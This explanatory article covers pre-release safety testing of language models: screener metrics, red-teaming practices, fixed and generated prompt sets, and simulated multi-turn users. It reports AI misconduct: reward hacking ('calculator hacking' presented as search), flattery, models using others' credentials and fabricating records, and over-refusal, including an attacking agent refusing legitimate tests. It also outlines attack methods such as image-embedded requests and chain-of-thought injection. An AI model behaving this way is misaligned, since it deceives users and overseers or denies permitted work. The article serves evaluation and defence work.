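# Automated screening of language model outputs in pre-release testing

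## Why models are tested before release, and what counts as an abnormal output

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or the latest message in a conversation. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests it by having it answer many prompts and searching the answers for abnormal outputs, which are answers the developer does not want the public to receive. The model being tested is called the candidate model. People cannot read all the answers, so automatic screeners do most of the reading and developers check some of the results.

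According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), pre-release tests help developers decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it and what the next round of safety training should work on. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix the problems they find and test again before deciding whether to release it.

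### Why behaviour has to be sampled

An engineer can work out what most programs will do with a given input by reading their code, but a language model's code reveals little about how the model will behave. It is a fairly short set of instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and the same instructions could run a well-behaved model or a dangerous one. The two models would differ in their parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than written by hand. Researchers can link some of these numbers to particular concepts or habits, but no one can yet read them and list the answers the model will give.

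The training data are also a poor guide to what a model will output. They are too large for anyone to read, and the model combines patterns from many texts, so it can answer questions that appear nowhere in the data. A developer who removes every recipe for a poison from the data still has to ask the model for one to learn whether it can work out the recipe from general chemistry.

Chance also affects a model's output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a technical report on faults in the company's Claude models, briefly describes how text generation works. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, it picks only from the most likely words, those whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. A different word early on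 can change the rest of the answer, so the same prompt may produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a prompt as the probability that one randomly drawn answer to it shows a given behaviour. Many prompts had an elicitation probability above zero but under 1%, so a tester who tried one of them once would almost certainly record a pass. Even jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) that the model refused on most draws sometimes produced useful instructions.

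Small probabilities matter because of the scale of use. Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of prompts, and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose every prompt had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would then have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. Over a million prompts, the chance of at least one failure exceeds 99.99%, and the developer should expect about ten. Real risk is less evenly spread. Much of it often comes from the few prompts with the largest elicitation probabilities, and a small test can easily miss all of them.

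Larger tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes studies that drew on about 1.3 million real conversations, but the company does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in every billion messages. Test prompts may also differ from what people type after release. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

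### Three kinds of abnormal output

Developers group their tests in different ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reported the model's tests at release, covers safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, safety in agentic work (tasks the model carries out through software tools) and alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as people intend). For screening, most unwanted outputs can be grouped as harmful content, dishonest or misaligned conduct, or malfunction, because a screener needs different evidence to detect each.

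**Harmful content** is text that makes harm more likely or more severe. The clearest example is a working answer to a dangerous request. Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals, including chlorine gas, and 9 biological substances. Content can also be harmful when the user means no harm. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for the appropriate dose of a drug, where a wrong answer could injure them.

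Harm can also build up over a conversation in which no single message looks alarming. The Indian newspaper Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's recommendations, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Anthropic fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point in such a simulated conversation. A screener that received the answers one at a time, without the surrounding messages, would have little evidence of the harm.

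A refusal can itself be an abnormal output, as when a person writes about wanting to die and the model replies that it cannot discuss the subject. The reply contains nothing dangerous, and a test that counts refusals would score it as a success. As Business Standard points out, a model that refused every question about suicide could do well on such a test without being any safer. Caroline Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic as saying that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". The person may need sympathy and a referral to human help. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but prone to leave out any referral to resources.

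Both replies are faulty because they leave something out, so a screener that looks for dangerous sentences will pass them. To catch them, the screener needs the user's message and some description of what a good answer would have contained. This is one reason developers also test for over-refusal, which is when a model declines requests that deserved an answer.

**Dishonest or misaligned conduct** covers answers that mislead the user, such as claims of work the model has not done, and actions that depart from what the user or developer intended. In a case OpenAI calls calculator hacking, the model used its browser tool as a calculator and presented the action as a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured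 across several models of the GPT-5 series.

Someone who read only the final answer might find nothing wrong with it, since the arithmetic may be correct. Comparing the answer with the log of what the browser did reveals the deception. To detect some behaviours, OpenAI also depends on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before answering. The company warns that it may no longer be able to detect these behaviours if future models' reasoning is harder to read.

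Abnormal outputs and harmful content overlap. Flattery counts as both, because praise for a bad plan misleads the user and may also hurt them. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of flattery.

**Malfunction** is defective text, such as garbled words, an endlessly repeated phrase, or an answer in the wrong language. Anthropic had trouble catching it, although it should be the easiest kind of abnormal output to catch because recognising it takes no judgement about ethics or intentions.

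### The Claude faults of 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Later that month, a few people who asked questions in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and others received code with obvious syntax errors. At first Anthropic found it hard to distinguish these reports from normal user feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become frequent and persistent. Its engineers found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models, all affecting models already in public use.

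The first bug began on August 5 and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first it affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

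The stray characters had a different cause, a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should rarely appear in the context, and the random draw sometimes picked them.

The third bug affected how the next token was drawn. Parts of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so different operations could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had dealt with one form of the problem. In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The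 shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also changed with irrelevant factors, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers, and it released new versions to a small "canary" group first. It writes that the evaluations missed the problems users were reporting partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final result would presumably count a response as a success even if a foreign word appeared halfway through. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation.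 Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

A very simple screener could have caught part of this, because a program can detect Thai script in a reply to an English question without understanding the reply. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. But no test of Sonnet 4 before its release could have revealed the routing error, which later sent some of its traffic to the wrong servers. In response, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

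### From prompts to a decision

Pre-release testing follows much the same sequence for every kind of failure. The developer gathers or writes prompts and has the candidate model answer them, often several times each. A screener flags the outputs that appear abnormal. People then examine the flagged outputs, and ideally a sample of the unflagged ones, and make the final decision on whether each is abnormal. This step is called adjudication. The developer uses those decisions to estimate the failure rate, which is the share of all outputs that are truly abnormal. The people responsible for the release use the estimate, along with other evidence, to decide whether to ship the model, fix it and test again, or hold it back.

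The estimate's reliability depends heavily on the screener's errors, which take more than one number to describe. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are abnormal and the screener flags 65.

| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of abnormal outputs that the screener flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of normal outputs that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are abnormal, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

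Low recall means that the screener misses failures, four of them in this example. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, since about three of every four flags they open are false alarms. Plain accuracy, the share of outputs labeled correctly, would be a bad substitute for these measures. This screener labels 947 of 1,000 outputs correctly, but one that never flagged anything would label about 980 correctly.

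Precision also depends on how rare failures are. If only 20 of 10,000 outputs are abnormal, the same screener, with the same recall and false positive rate, flags 16 abnormal outputs and 499 normal ones. Precision drops to about 3%, so reviewers have to open about 32 flagged outputs for each real failure they find.

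## What human testers find, and why they cannot read everything

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce abnormal outputs. A human red-teamer talks to the model as an attacker or an ordinary user might, reads each answer and decides what to type next. This is a good way to find new kinds of failure but a very slow way to review a large number of answers.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

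Most companies have good reasons to keep their red-teaming results private. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early exception, in which Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its language models. Nearly all of them came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

Anthropic asked workers to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It suggested a few topics but left the choice to the workers, and it deliberately did not define "harmful". Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. At each turn the model gave two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. After about four turns, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a task of five conversations.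 They could finish at least two tasks an hour, so a conversation took about six minutes or less.

The project collected 38,961 attacks, and the workers considered roughly 35% of them successful. Some attacks asked for insults or slurs, while others subtly tried to draw out misinformation. Requests for help with lying, cheating and other nonviolent misconduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were harder to recognise as harmful. Another 916 attacks sought personal information, and some of the addresses the models supplied were invented.

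The workers attacked 12 models without knowing which was which. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. The hardest to attack were those that generated 16 answers and showed only the two that a scoring program rated least harmful. However, the researchers thought these models were often harmless only because they were evasive.

Even this project relied on a model for much of the reading. Anthropic trained it on the workers' choices and used it to score every answer for harmfulness. Additional human reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations, about 3% of the total, and often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

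### Professional teams and public competitions

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team begins with the damage a product could do and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it, so the same model needs different tests when it helps with creative writing than when it summarises patient records.

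Microsoft's testers play ordinary users as well as attackers, since people can run into harmful answers by accident. For each finding, the team describes the system, the kind of user the tester was playing, the steps that reproduce the failure, the weakness behind it and the harm that could follow. In one operation, a model that accepted both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers placed the same kind of request inside an image.

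Competitions bring in many more people for shorter periods. Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* (2023) describes one at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, where participants had 50 minutes at one of 156 computers. They chose from a list of tasks, such as making a model claim to be human or do bad maths, and submitted their successes for grading. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. The rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile phone industry's trade body, GSMA, set 25-minute sessions and required two of three reviewers to accept each success.

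The security company Gray Swan runs a permanent online version called Arena. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* stated in early December 2026 that Arena had held 19 challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. The company's marketing page, *Test Safety at Scale*, lists more than 23,000 participants. In one challenge, an attack counted only if it worked in all of several test cases, so a single lucky answer was not enough. Gray Swan reports that about 7% of the 64,844 submissions passed.

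*Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, in Forbes' Bosnian edition, profiles one participant, Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer. In one challenge he tried to make unreleased models disclose medical records and print the full lyrics of "Hotel California". He entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000.

### What people do better

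People can notice a kind of failure before anyone has named it. Anthropic gave its reviewers 20 topic labels, and they often had to choose "Other". In informal testing, its staff found that a model asked to play a malevolent character would produce offensive text it otherwise avoided. None of the crowdworkers' attacks had revealed this. An automated screener that sorts answers into fixed categories would probably miss a new kind of harm or misclassify it.

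The Microsoft team wondered what someone could do with an unusually persuasive model. They got one to act as a scammer and connected it to speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A standard test set would not have included this scheme, because someone had to think of it first.

People also draw on context that a single answer does not contain. Microsoft's team asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without specifying their genders, then recorded the genders by hand in 50 images per prompt. Only the whole set can show a bias, because a single picture of a female secretary with a male boss is normal. In other tests, the team played users who had lost a loved one or were thinking of harming themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that judging such conversations takes emotional intelligence, and the team is working with specialists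 in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging them.

Some answers take expert knowledge to judge. Ganguli and colleagues could not be sure that their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to tell whether instructions for making a drug would work. A tester without that knowledge may flag useless instructions as dangerous, or miss the one step an attacker needed in an answer that looks harmless. Microsoft's team found that language models could reliably recognise hate speech and explicit sexual content but were less dependable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where it called in specialists. Its report gives no error rates, and it covers models only up to 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since.

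### Cost and reading time

Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on its crowdworkers, or about $1.54 per attack. Engineering, training and computing raised the cost of the project at least tenfold. Competitions can be much cheaper per attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) describes a month-long contest on Gray Swan Arena that produced 1.8 million attacks and over 60,000 successes. The prize pool was $171,800, less than ten cents per attack. But only 161 of the thousands of participants won prizes, so most of the work was unpaid. A developer can hardly count on unpaid work for routine checks of every new version.

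People also produce attacks slowly. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Dreadnode in which one person, with an AI agent doing most of the work, ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. At ten conversations an hour, one of Anthropic's crowdworkers would have needed about 67 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, since a full assessment with the same tools takes days. Microsoft has also stopped relying on manual testing alone, because there are too many products and too many kinds of attack for people to cover by hand. Its team now uses PyRIT, a program it wrote to generate variations of prompts, send them to a model and score the answers.

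The hardest limit is reading. OpenAI's studies used about 1.3 million conversations. If a person spent one minute on each, reading them all would take

1,300,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 21,700 hours,

or about 12 working years of 1,800 hours. A hundred people could finish in roughly six weeks. At $20 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid some of its workers, the wages would come to about $430,000, which a large developer could afford. The delay is more serious, because the developer may fix a problem and then have to test the new version all over again.

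One minute per conversation is also optimistic. Conversations at the DEF CON event averaged more than nine messages, and anyone checking a medical answer would need to look things up. At five minutes per conversation, the job would take 60 working years. Having three people read each one, as Anthropic did with its sample, would bring that to 180. If a certain failure appeared in one conversation in 200,000, a reader spending a minute on each would go nearly two working years between examples on average, and probably no one could stay alert for that long.

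### Gaps in coverage

About 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template to save time, asking for an insult about one group after another and changing the letter it had to start with. This made sense for workers paid by the task, but Anthropic learned little from it. Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attempts to make the models write harmful code, although the models had learned some Python.

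Language is another gap. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training given only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. All four languages have a great deal of text online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the result needs checking in languages with less. Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful in a different political or cultural setting, and translating English prompts does not settle that.

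Competitions bring in a wider range of testers, but organisers often choose the tasks. A participant who has 50 minutes and earns points only for listed tasks has little reason to pursue something odd that isn't listed. Feffer and Sinha (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater".

### Results that do not carry over

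A red-teamer's conversation is hard to repeat on the next version of a model because each message responds to the model's last answer. The new version will probably answer differently, so the second or third message may no longer make sense. Some of Anthropic's workers were also much better at attacking than others, so a model might look safer because it happened to get weaker testers. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for this, and their main findings held up.

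Developers can at least save the prompts that drew unsafe responses and test later models on them. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI reused difficult requests from users and human red-teamers, and reported that the model handled them more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked that jailbreaks from previous rounds no longer worked. Such tests can show that a developer has fixed old problems, but the developer may have trained the model on similar examples.

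Real attackers change their methods for each new target, and NIST, the US standards agency, says that competitions give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real attackers. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan similarly warns that good results on fixed tests can create a false sense of security. His company sells the alternative to fixed tests, but his reasoning is sound. Each new version needs new attacks, so people have to spend the time again.

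### Distress

A red-teamer testing whether a model will write racist propaganda may have to adopt the outlook and coded language of a white supremacist, as well as read disturbing text. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers describe guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. It also cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. The participants showed signs of stress even though they knew the learner was not real, and the effect was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

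Repeated exposure to traumatic material at work is one of the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), content moderators have relied on this criterion in lawsuits against their employers.

Anthropic's reviewers fared better, rating how upset they felt at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and several said they enjoyed the work. But that average comes from 49 optional survey responses by 15 people, who could preview each conversation and skip it. It is weak evidence of how the work affects someone who has to read accounts of child abuse every day.

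Screening does not remove this problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, a person who read everything would see 20 abnormal ones. A person who read only the 65 flagged outputs would still see 16, with much less ordinary text between them.

### Known and unknown harms

Automation may save time but look only for harms that developers already know about. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, raises this objection to studies in which automated attackers outperform people. Such studies start from a fixed list of harms. A program can search the list more thoroughly than a person, but it cannot find harms that are missing from it. Gaikwad compares this to pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and further tests on that group would not have revealed that the devices missed dangerously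 low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients. Researchers discovered this after decades of use.

In a small experiment, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 75 harmful requests in English. An automatic screener marked none of the answers as unsafe. When a program translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the screener marked 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) as unsafe. The difference is suggestive, but the 375 answers came from the same 75 requests, and translation or screening errors may account for some of the marks.

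The experiment also supports the case for automation. Once Gaikwad had decided to look beyond English, programs did the translating, testing and labelling on a laptop in about two hours. Gaikwad accepts that machines should search the list and wants people from more places to extend it. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the Dreadnode study, told Help Net Security that automation lets testers spend less time setting up software and more time thinking about how a model behaves and what the tests have missed.

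Automated attackers can sometimes find attack methods that people have not. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned to attack other models over many rounds of practice. OpenAI says the model discovered a method its researchers had never seen, which was to insert a false entry into another model's chain of thought so that the target would act on it. But OpenAI had built the system mainly to hijack models with hidden instructions, so this was a new way to cause a harm the company already had in mind, whereas Gaikwad's objection concerns harms that nobody has thought to look for.

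Automated attackers also have blind spots. Dheekonda has seen an attacking agent refuse to prepare legitimate tests because it judged the request harmful. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models repeatedly trained on a narrow set of outputs can stop producing the rarer ones, and lists several methods that reward attackers for trying different attacks.

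Whether automation frees people to look for unknown harms depends largely on what developers do with the time it saves. They could hire more specialists and speakers of other languages, or employ fewer testers. In Gaikwad's experiment, one of the highest rates of unsafe answers was 24%, or six answers, for a group of 25 requests in Yoruba. No Yoruba speaker has checked those six answers.

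## Producing the outputs to be screened

A screener can flag only what the candidate model writes, so the choice of prompts limits what a test can find. If Gaikwad had sent requests only in English, even a perfect screener could not have flagged problems in the model's answers in other languages.

Developers take prompts from human red-teamers, real conversations with earlier models, and fixed test sets. They also have other models write prompts or play the user.

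### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a list of prompts that stays the same from one model to the next. This makes models easier to compare than when different people attack each one, but only if developers use the same list. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, and evaluations of the leading models used only 12 of them. To make comparison easier, *HELM Safety* ran 24 models on the same five sets, which covered violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

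Some prompt sets contain only requests that a model ought to refuse. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranking, which the company retired in January 2025, used 1,000 human-written prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model with the fewest serious violations ranked first. A model that refused every request would presumably have ranked first, despite being useless.

Developers also need harmless requests to test for over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five test sets and pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. The harmless requests need to be this closely matched because a model that supplies cake recipes may still refuse a nurse who asks about overdoses. The index averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, giving more weight to the first.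 If the first counted double, a model that refused everything would score 100% on it and 0% on the second, for an average of about 67%. A model that refused 95% of the harmful requests and answered 90% of the harmless ones would average about 93%.

Refusals can also inflate a model's score in tests of honesty. When OpenAI tested an earlier generation of Claude models for hallucination (stating false things as fact), the models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. This kept them from making many false statements but made them less useful, and they were still often wrong when they answered. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini refused less and hallucinated more. The Claude models would therefore have done better than OpenAI's on a test that counted only false statements, but worse on one that counted only answers.

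### Deciding what a good answer is

The Artificial Analysis index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the answers easier to score, but a developer about to release a model has to test the difficult subjects too.

Anthropic published recommendations for such tests in November 2026. It points out that when companies call a model safer than its predecessor, they mean that it scored better on tests somebody built. According to Ryan, one of the main recommendations is to choose a measure with construct validity, meaning that it captures the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. A refusal rate often lacks this property. Anthropic says that on biology and cybersecurity, "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal". The model should help with legitimate requests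 while withholding the operational details that would let someone do harm.

Labeling a prompt "harmful" or "harmless" is not enough when it can be answered either safely or harmfully. If a user asks how a disease spreads, the model could refuse, explain the general biology, or give details that would help an attacker, and only the second response is right. Someone has to write down in advance which details count as general biology and which would help an attacker. Anthropic recommends that subject specialists do this with researchers who know how to sample and score answers.

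Scores can also change when a test switches from multiple-choice to open questions, or even when the answer options appear in a different order. Few people ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so a developer interested in what users will read should probably have the model write a full answer.

Developers must also decide whether to leave the usual safeguards on. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, where filters may block a request before the model answers, but runs open models without such filters. Its scores therefore don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic switches safeguards off in some tests to see how the model behaves without them, which can be dangerous if the model can act outside the test. After incidents of its own, the company temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and began monitoring the remaining web-search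 tests in real time.

Fixed sets become less informative as developers reuse them. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes companies testing their own models throughout development, which gives them many chances to adjust the model to the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company often builds a fixed set after identifying a failure, then runs the set on later models to see whether the failure has come back. The sets for its GPT-6.2 models cover behaviour such as getting round an explicit restriction and hiding an obstacle that kept the model from finishing a task.

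### Prompts written by another model

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write prompts for testing another, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model.

Perez and colleagues gave Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and had it continue the list repeatedly until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot being tested then answered each question. A classifier, a smaller version of Gopher trained on labelled conversations, scored each answer for offensiveness and flagged 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. Some of these flags were probably wrong, and the researchers advise having people or other classifiers check the results when a classifier produces many false positives.

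Only 2.3% of the questions were offensive, compared with 36% of the opening questions in a set written by paid human attackers. The chatbot answered one innocent request, to name two things it loved about the user, by saying that the user was friendly and, unlike some humans, not an idiot. Of the 100 phrases in the chatbot's answers that most often went with a flag, 37 appeared nowhere in the human attackers' data. People trying to provoke a chatbot may never send the ordinary questions that also lead to flagged answers.

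A yield of 3.7% means that most of the computing goes on answers with nothing wrong in them, so the researchers tried to write more effective questions. One method showed Gopher five earlier questions as examples before it wrote a new one. The chance of picking an earlier question was proportional to

*e*^(10*r*),

where *r* is the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the answer was offensive. A question whose answer scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to serve as an example as one whose answer scored 0.1.

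Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the question writer for drawing out offensive answers, raised the rate of offensive answers to more than 40%. But 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The researchers therefore got far more examples of one weakness but little information about others. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original style of question kept the questions more varied but led to fewer offensive answers.

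The researchers could also aim the questions at a particular failure by changing the heading. When they asked for questions about a person's phone number, 3,206 of 100,000 answers contained one. Some were real, including a hospital's number that the chatbot gave as its own. A simple search for digits in the right pattern found the numbers. The same method with home addresses produced only one match, which looked made up.

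If the screening had found no problems, it would have shown only that the chatbot was at low risk on questions like these. A model that writes questions also has biases from its training data, so some subjects may hardly appear even among half a million questions. Generating more questions helps, as does asking for the neglected subjects by name once someone has noticed that they are missing.

Later methods keep the same basic steps but give the question writer more guidance or more freedom. For its election tests, Anthropic has experts decide what matters and write some questions, and then a model writes hundreds more in the same format. OpenAI uses auditor agents, which have much more freedom. These models change a task or its surroundings, watch how the model under test responds, and use that to plan the next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and making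 up replacement records without telling the user. A list of questions would be unlikely to reveal either behavior, because a model can't do these things without something to log in to or records to lose.

Auditor agents use a lot of computing power, and two models are hard to compare when each has faced different attempts. OpenAI therefore confirms what the agents find and, where its existing tests have a gap, builds a fixed test from the finding.

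### Simulated users

Some failures appear only after several messages. Anthropic notes that people often extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Anthropic therefore recommends testing longer conversations, and its *Building safeguards for Claude* lists them among the company's pre-release tests. Each message has to fit the model's last reply, so testers can have another model play the user.

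In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach in October 2026 to test ten models as AI companions, chatbots that act as the user's friend or partner. They began with 13 types of harm, including manipulation, hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, and had a model break these down into 135 specific behaviours. Software then combined traits such as age, mood and financial situation into 39,000 imaginary users. After removing contradictory ones, such as a married schoolchild, the researchers drew 100 users for each type of harm. Each of these 1,300 users received a suitable companion and a situation designed to test one of the behaviours.

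Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash simulated the users. Its instructions named the behaviour under test and told it to apply pressure. The model playing the companion received only a description of its character and the conversation so far. A judge, a general language model following written instructions, then labelled the whole conversation safe or unsafe.

The researchers ran the 1,300 situations separately at four lengths. A turn here is one user message and one reply. The table gives the percentage of conversations labelled unsafe for some of the models and the average for all ten.

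| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24 | 3.50 | 5.09 | 5.39 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.73 | 8.42 | 10.13 | 9.62 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63 | 10.30 | 14.78 | 18.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02 | 40.49 | 51.30 | 57.91 |
| Average of ten models | 9.80 | 19.71 | 25.08 | 28.14 |

MiniMax-M3 looked slightly safer than GLM 5.3 Flash in one-turn conversations but failed nearly twice as often in seven-turn ones. Among the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, only 16% did so in the first reply. Another 16% were fine until the sixth or seventh reply, so a tester who stopped after five turns would have passed them.

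The rising average does not prove that pressure wears models down. A longer conversation also gives a model more chances to fail, and one bad reply makes the whole conversation unsafe. A model with a constant 5% chance of failure in each reply would fail in

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

of seven-turn conversations without becoming any less careful. For the person using the companion, the cause may not matter much. But a developer should not compare a rate per conversation with a rate per reply, or compare two models at different lengths.

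The results also depend on which model plays the user. Liao and colleagues tried four models in this role, on 130 of the situations and with three of the companions. The share of unsafe conversations ranged from 5.13% with GPT-4o mini to 18.65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they chose Gemini because it drew out the most failures. That choice makes sense when searching for failures, but it means the 28% comes from conversations with a simulated user that was unusually good at producing them. Gemini's own safety filter cut short 819 of the 52,000 conversations. The researchers left these out of the results, though they may well have been among the more extreme.

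A low overall failure rate can hide a weakness in one area. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in under 4% of conversations across all lengths, but in 27% of those about infidelity, where the companion might declare its love for someone other than the user. General safety tests are unlikely to include this situation. People may disagree about how harmful it is, but it could upset someone who relies on the companion for emotional support.

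Longer conversations require generating more messages. With ten models and 1,300 situations, single-turn conversations require 13,000 replies. Running all four conversation lengths requires about 208,000 replies, plus the same number of messages from the simulated user.

Cisco tested 15 proprietary models with single prompts and with attacks spread over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% over several turns. Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often over several turns than with single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models, at about 8%. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but that interest does not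 easily explain the Nova results. They suggest that a developer cannot predict a model's multi-turn rate by adding a fixed amount to its single-prompt rate.

### Difficult prompts and ordinary use

The percentages in these studies are much higher than the failure rates most users will see. Scale AI described almost all of its prompts as deliberate attempts to get a harmful answer, and Liao and colleagues told their simulated users to apply pressure. Testers choose such prompts because a sample of ordinary messages would produce few failures to study.

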